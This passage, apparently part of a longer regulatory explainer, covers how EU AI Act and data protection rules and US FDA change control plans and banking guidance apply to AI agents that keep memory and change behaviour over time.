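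Free-form notes fit the exception less easily because a provider can't list everything an agent might write. The provider could say in advance that the agent will keep notes, but that gives little information about how its behaviour will change, so it is unclear whether gradual drift would count as a foreseen change. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that if an agent's memory changes its behaviour and contains personal data, the AI Act and data protection law both call for memory that is limited, auditable and erasable. A narrow design, such as a form with fixed fields for each supplier's currency and date format, would be much easier to document than free-form notes.

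Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. An agent that stores its own decisions and reads them before making new ones creates such a feedback loop, even if its weights never change. The article also requires accuracy, robustness and protection against attacks such as data poisoning, but it doesn't specify how many test runs are needed or when to retest.

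Companies that use another developer's model may have these duties too. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains that an organisation can become a provider by building an agent for a high-risk purpose or by substantially modifying a high-risk system. Splitting the work among several agents doesn't avoid the rules. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, linked agents that together serve a high-risk purpose count as one system.

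Data protection law still applies to the expense agent, whatever its risk class. In February 2026, Spain's data protection authority published guidance on agents, which *AI Agents Under EU Law* summarises. The authority asks organisations to keep memories separate for different users and purposes, set strict limits on how long they keep them, and make deletion possible. These rules protect the people in the records, but they don't require anyone to check whether the agent's decisions have got worse.

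### Rules in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration has a more detailed procedure for planned changes to medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan when it applies to sell the device. The plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

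The plan can include automatic updates and updates that differ between hospitals, but the changes must be specific enough to test and must keep the device within its intended use. A plan that said only "the agent will learn from experience" would be far too vague. A plan could, however, allow a program that detects sepsis to adjust its alarm threshold to local patients, within a stated range and after a set test.

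These plans apply only to software that counts as a medical device. An agent that books a clinic's appointments and remembers which patients prefer mornings would not normally need one. In April 2026, US banking regulators replaced their guidance on managing models and stated that the new version does not cover generative or agentic AI. They have announced a request for information on the subject, but for now a US bank has no official template for controlling changes to an agent that learns.
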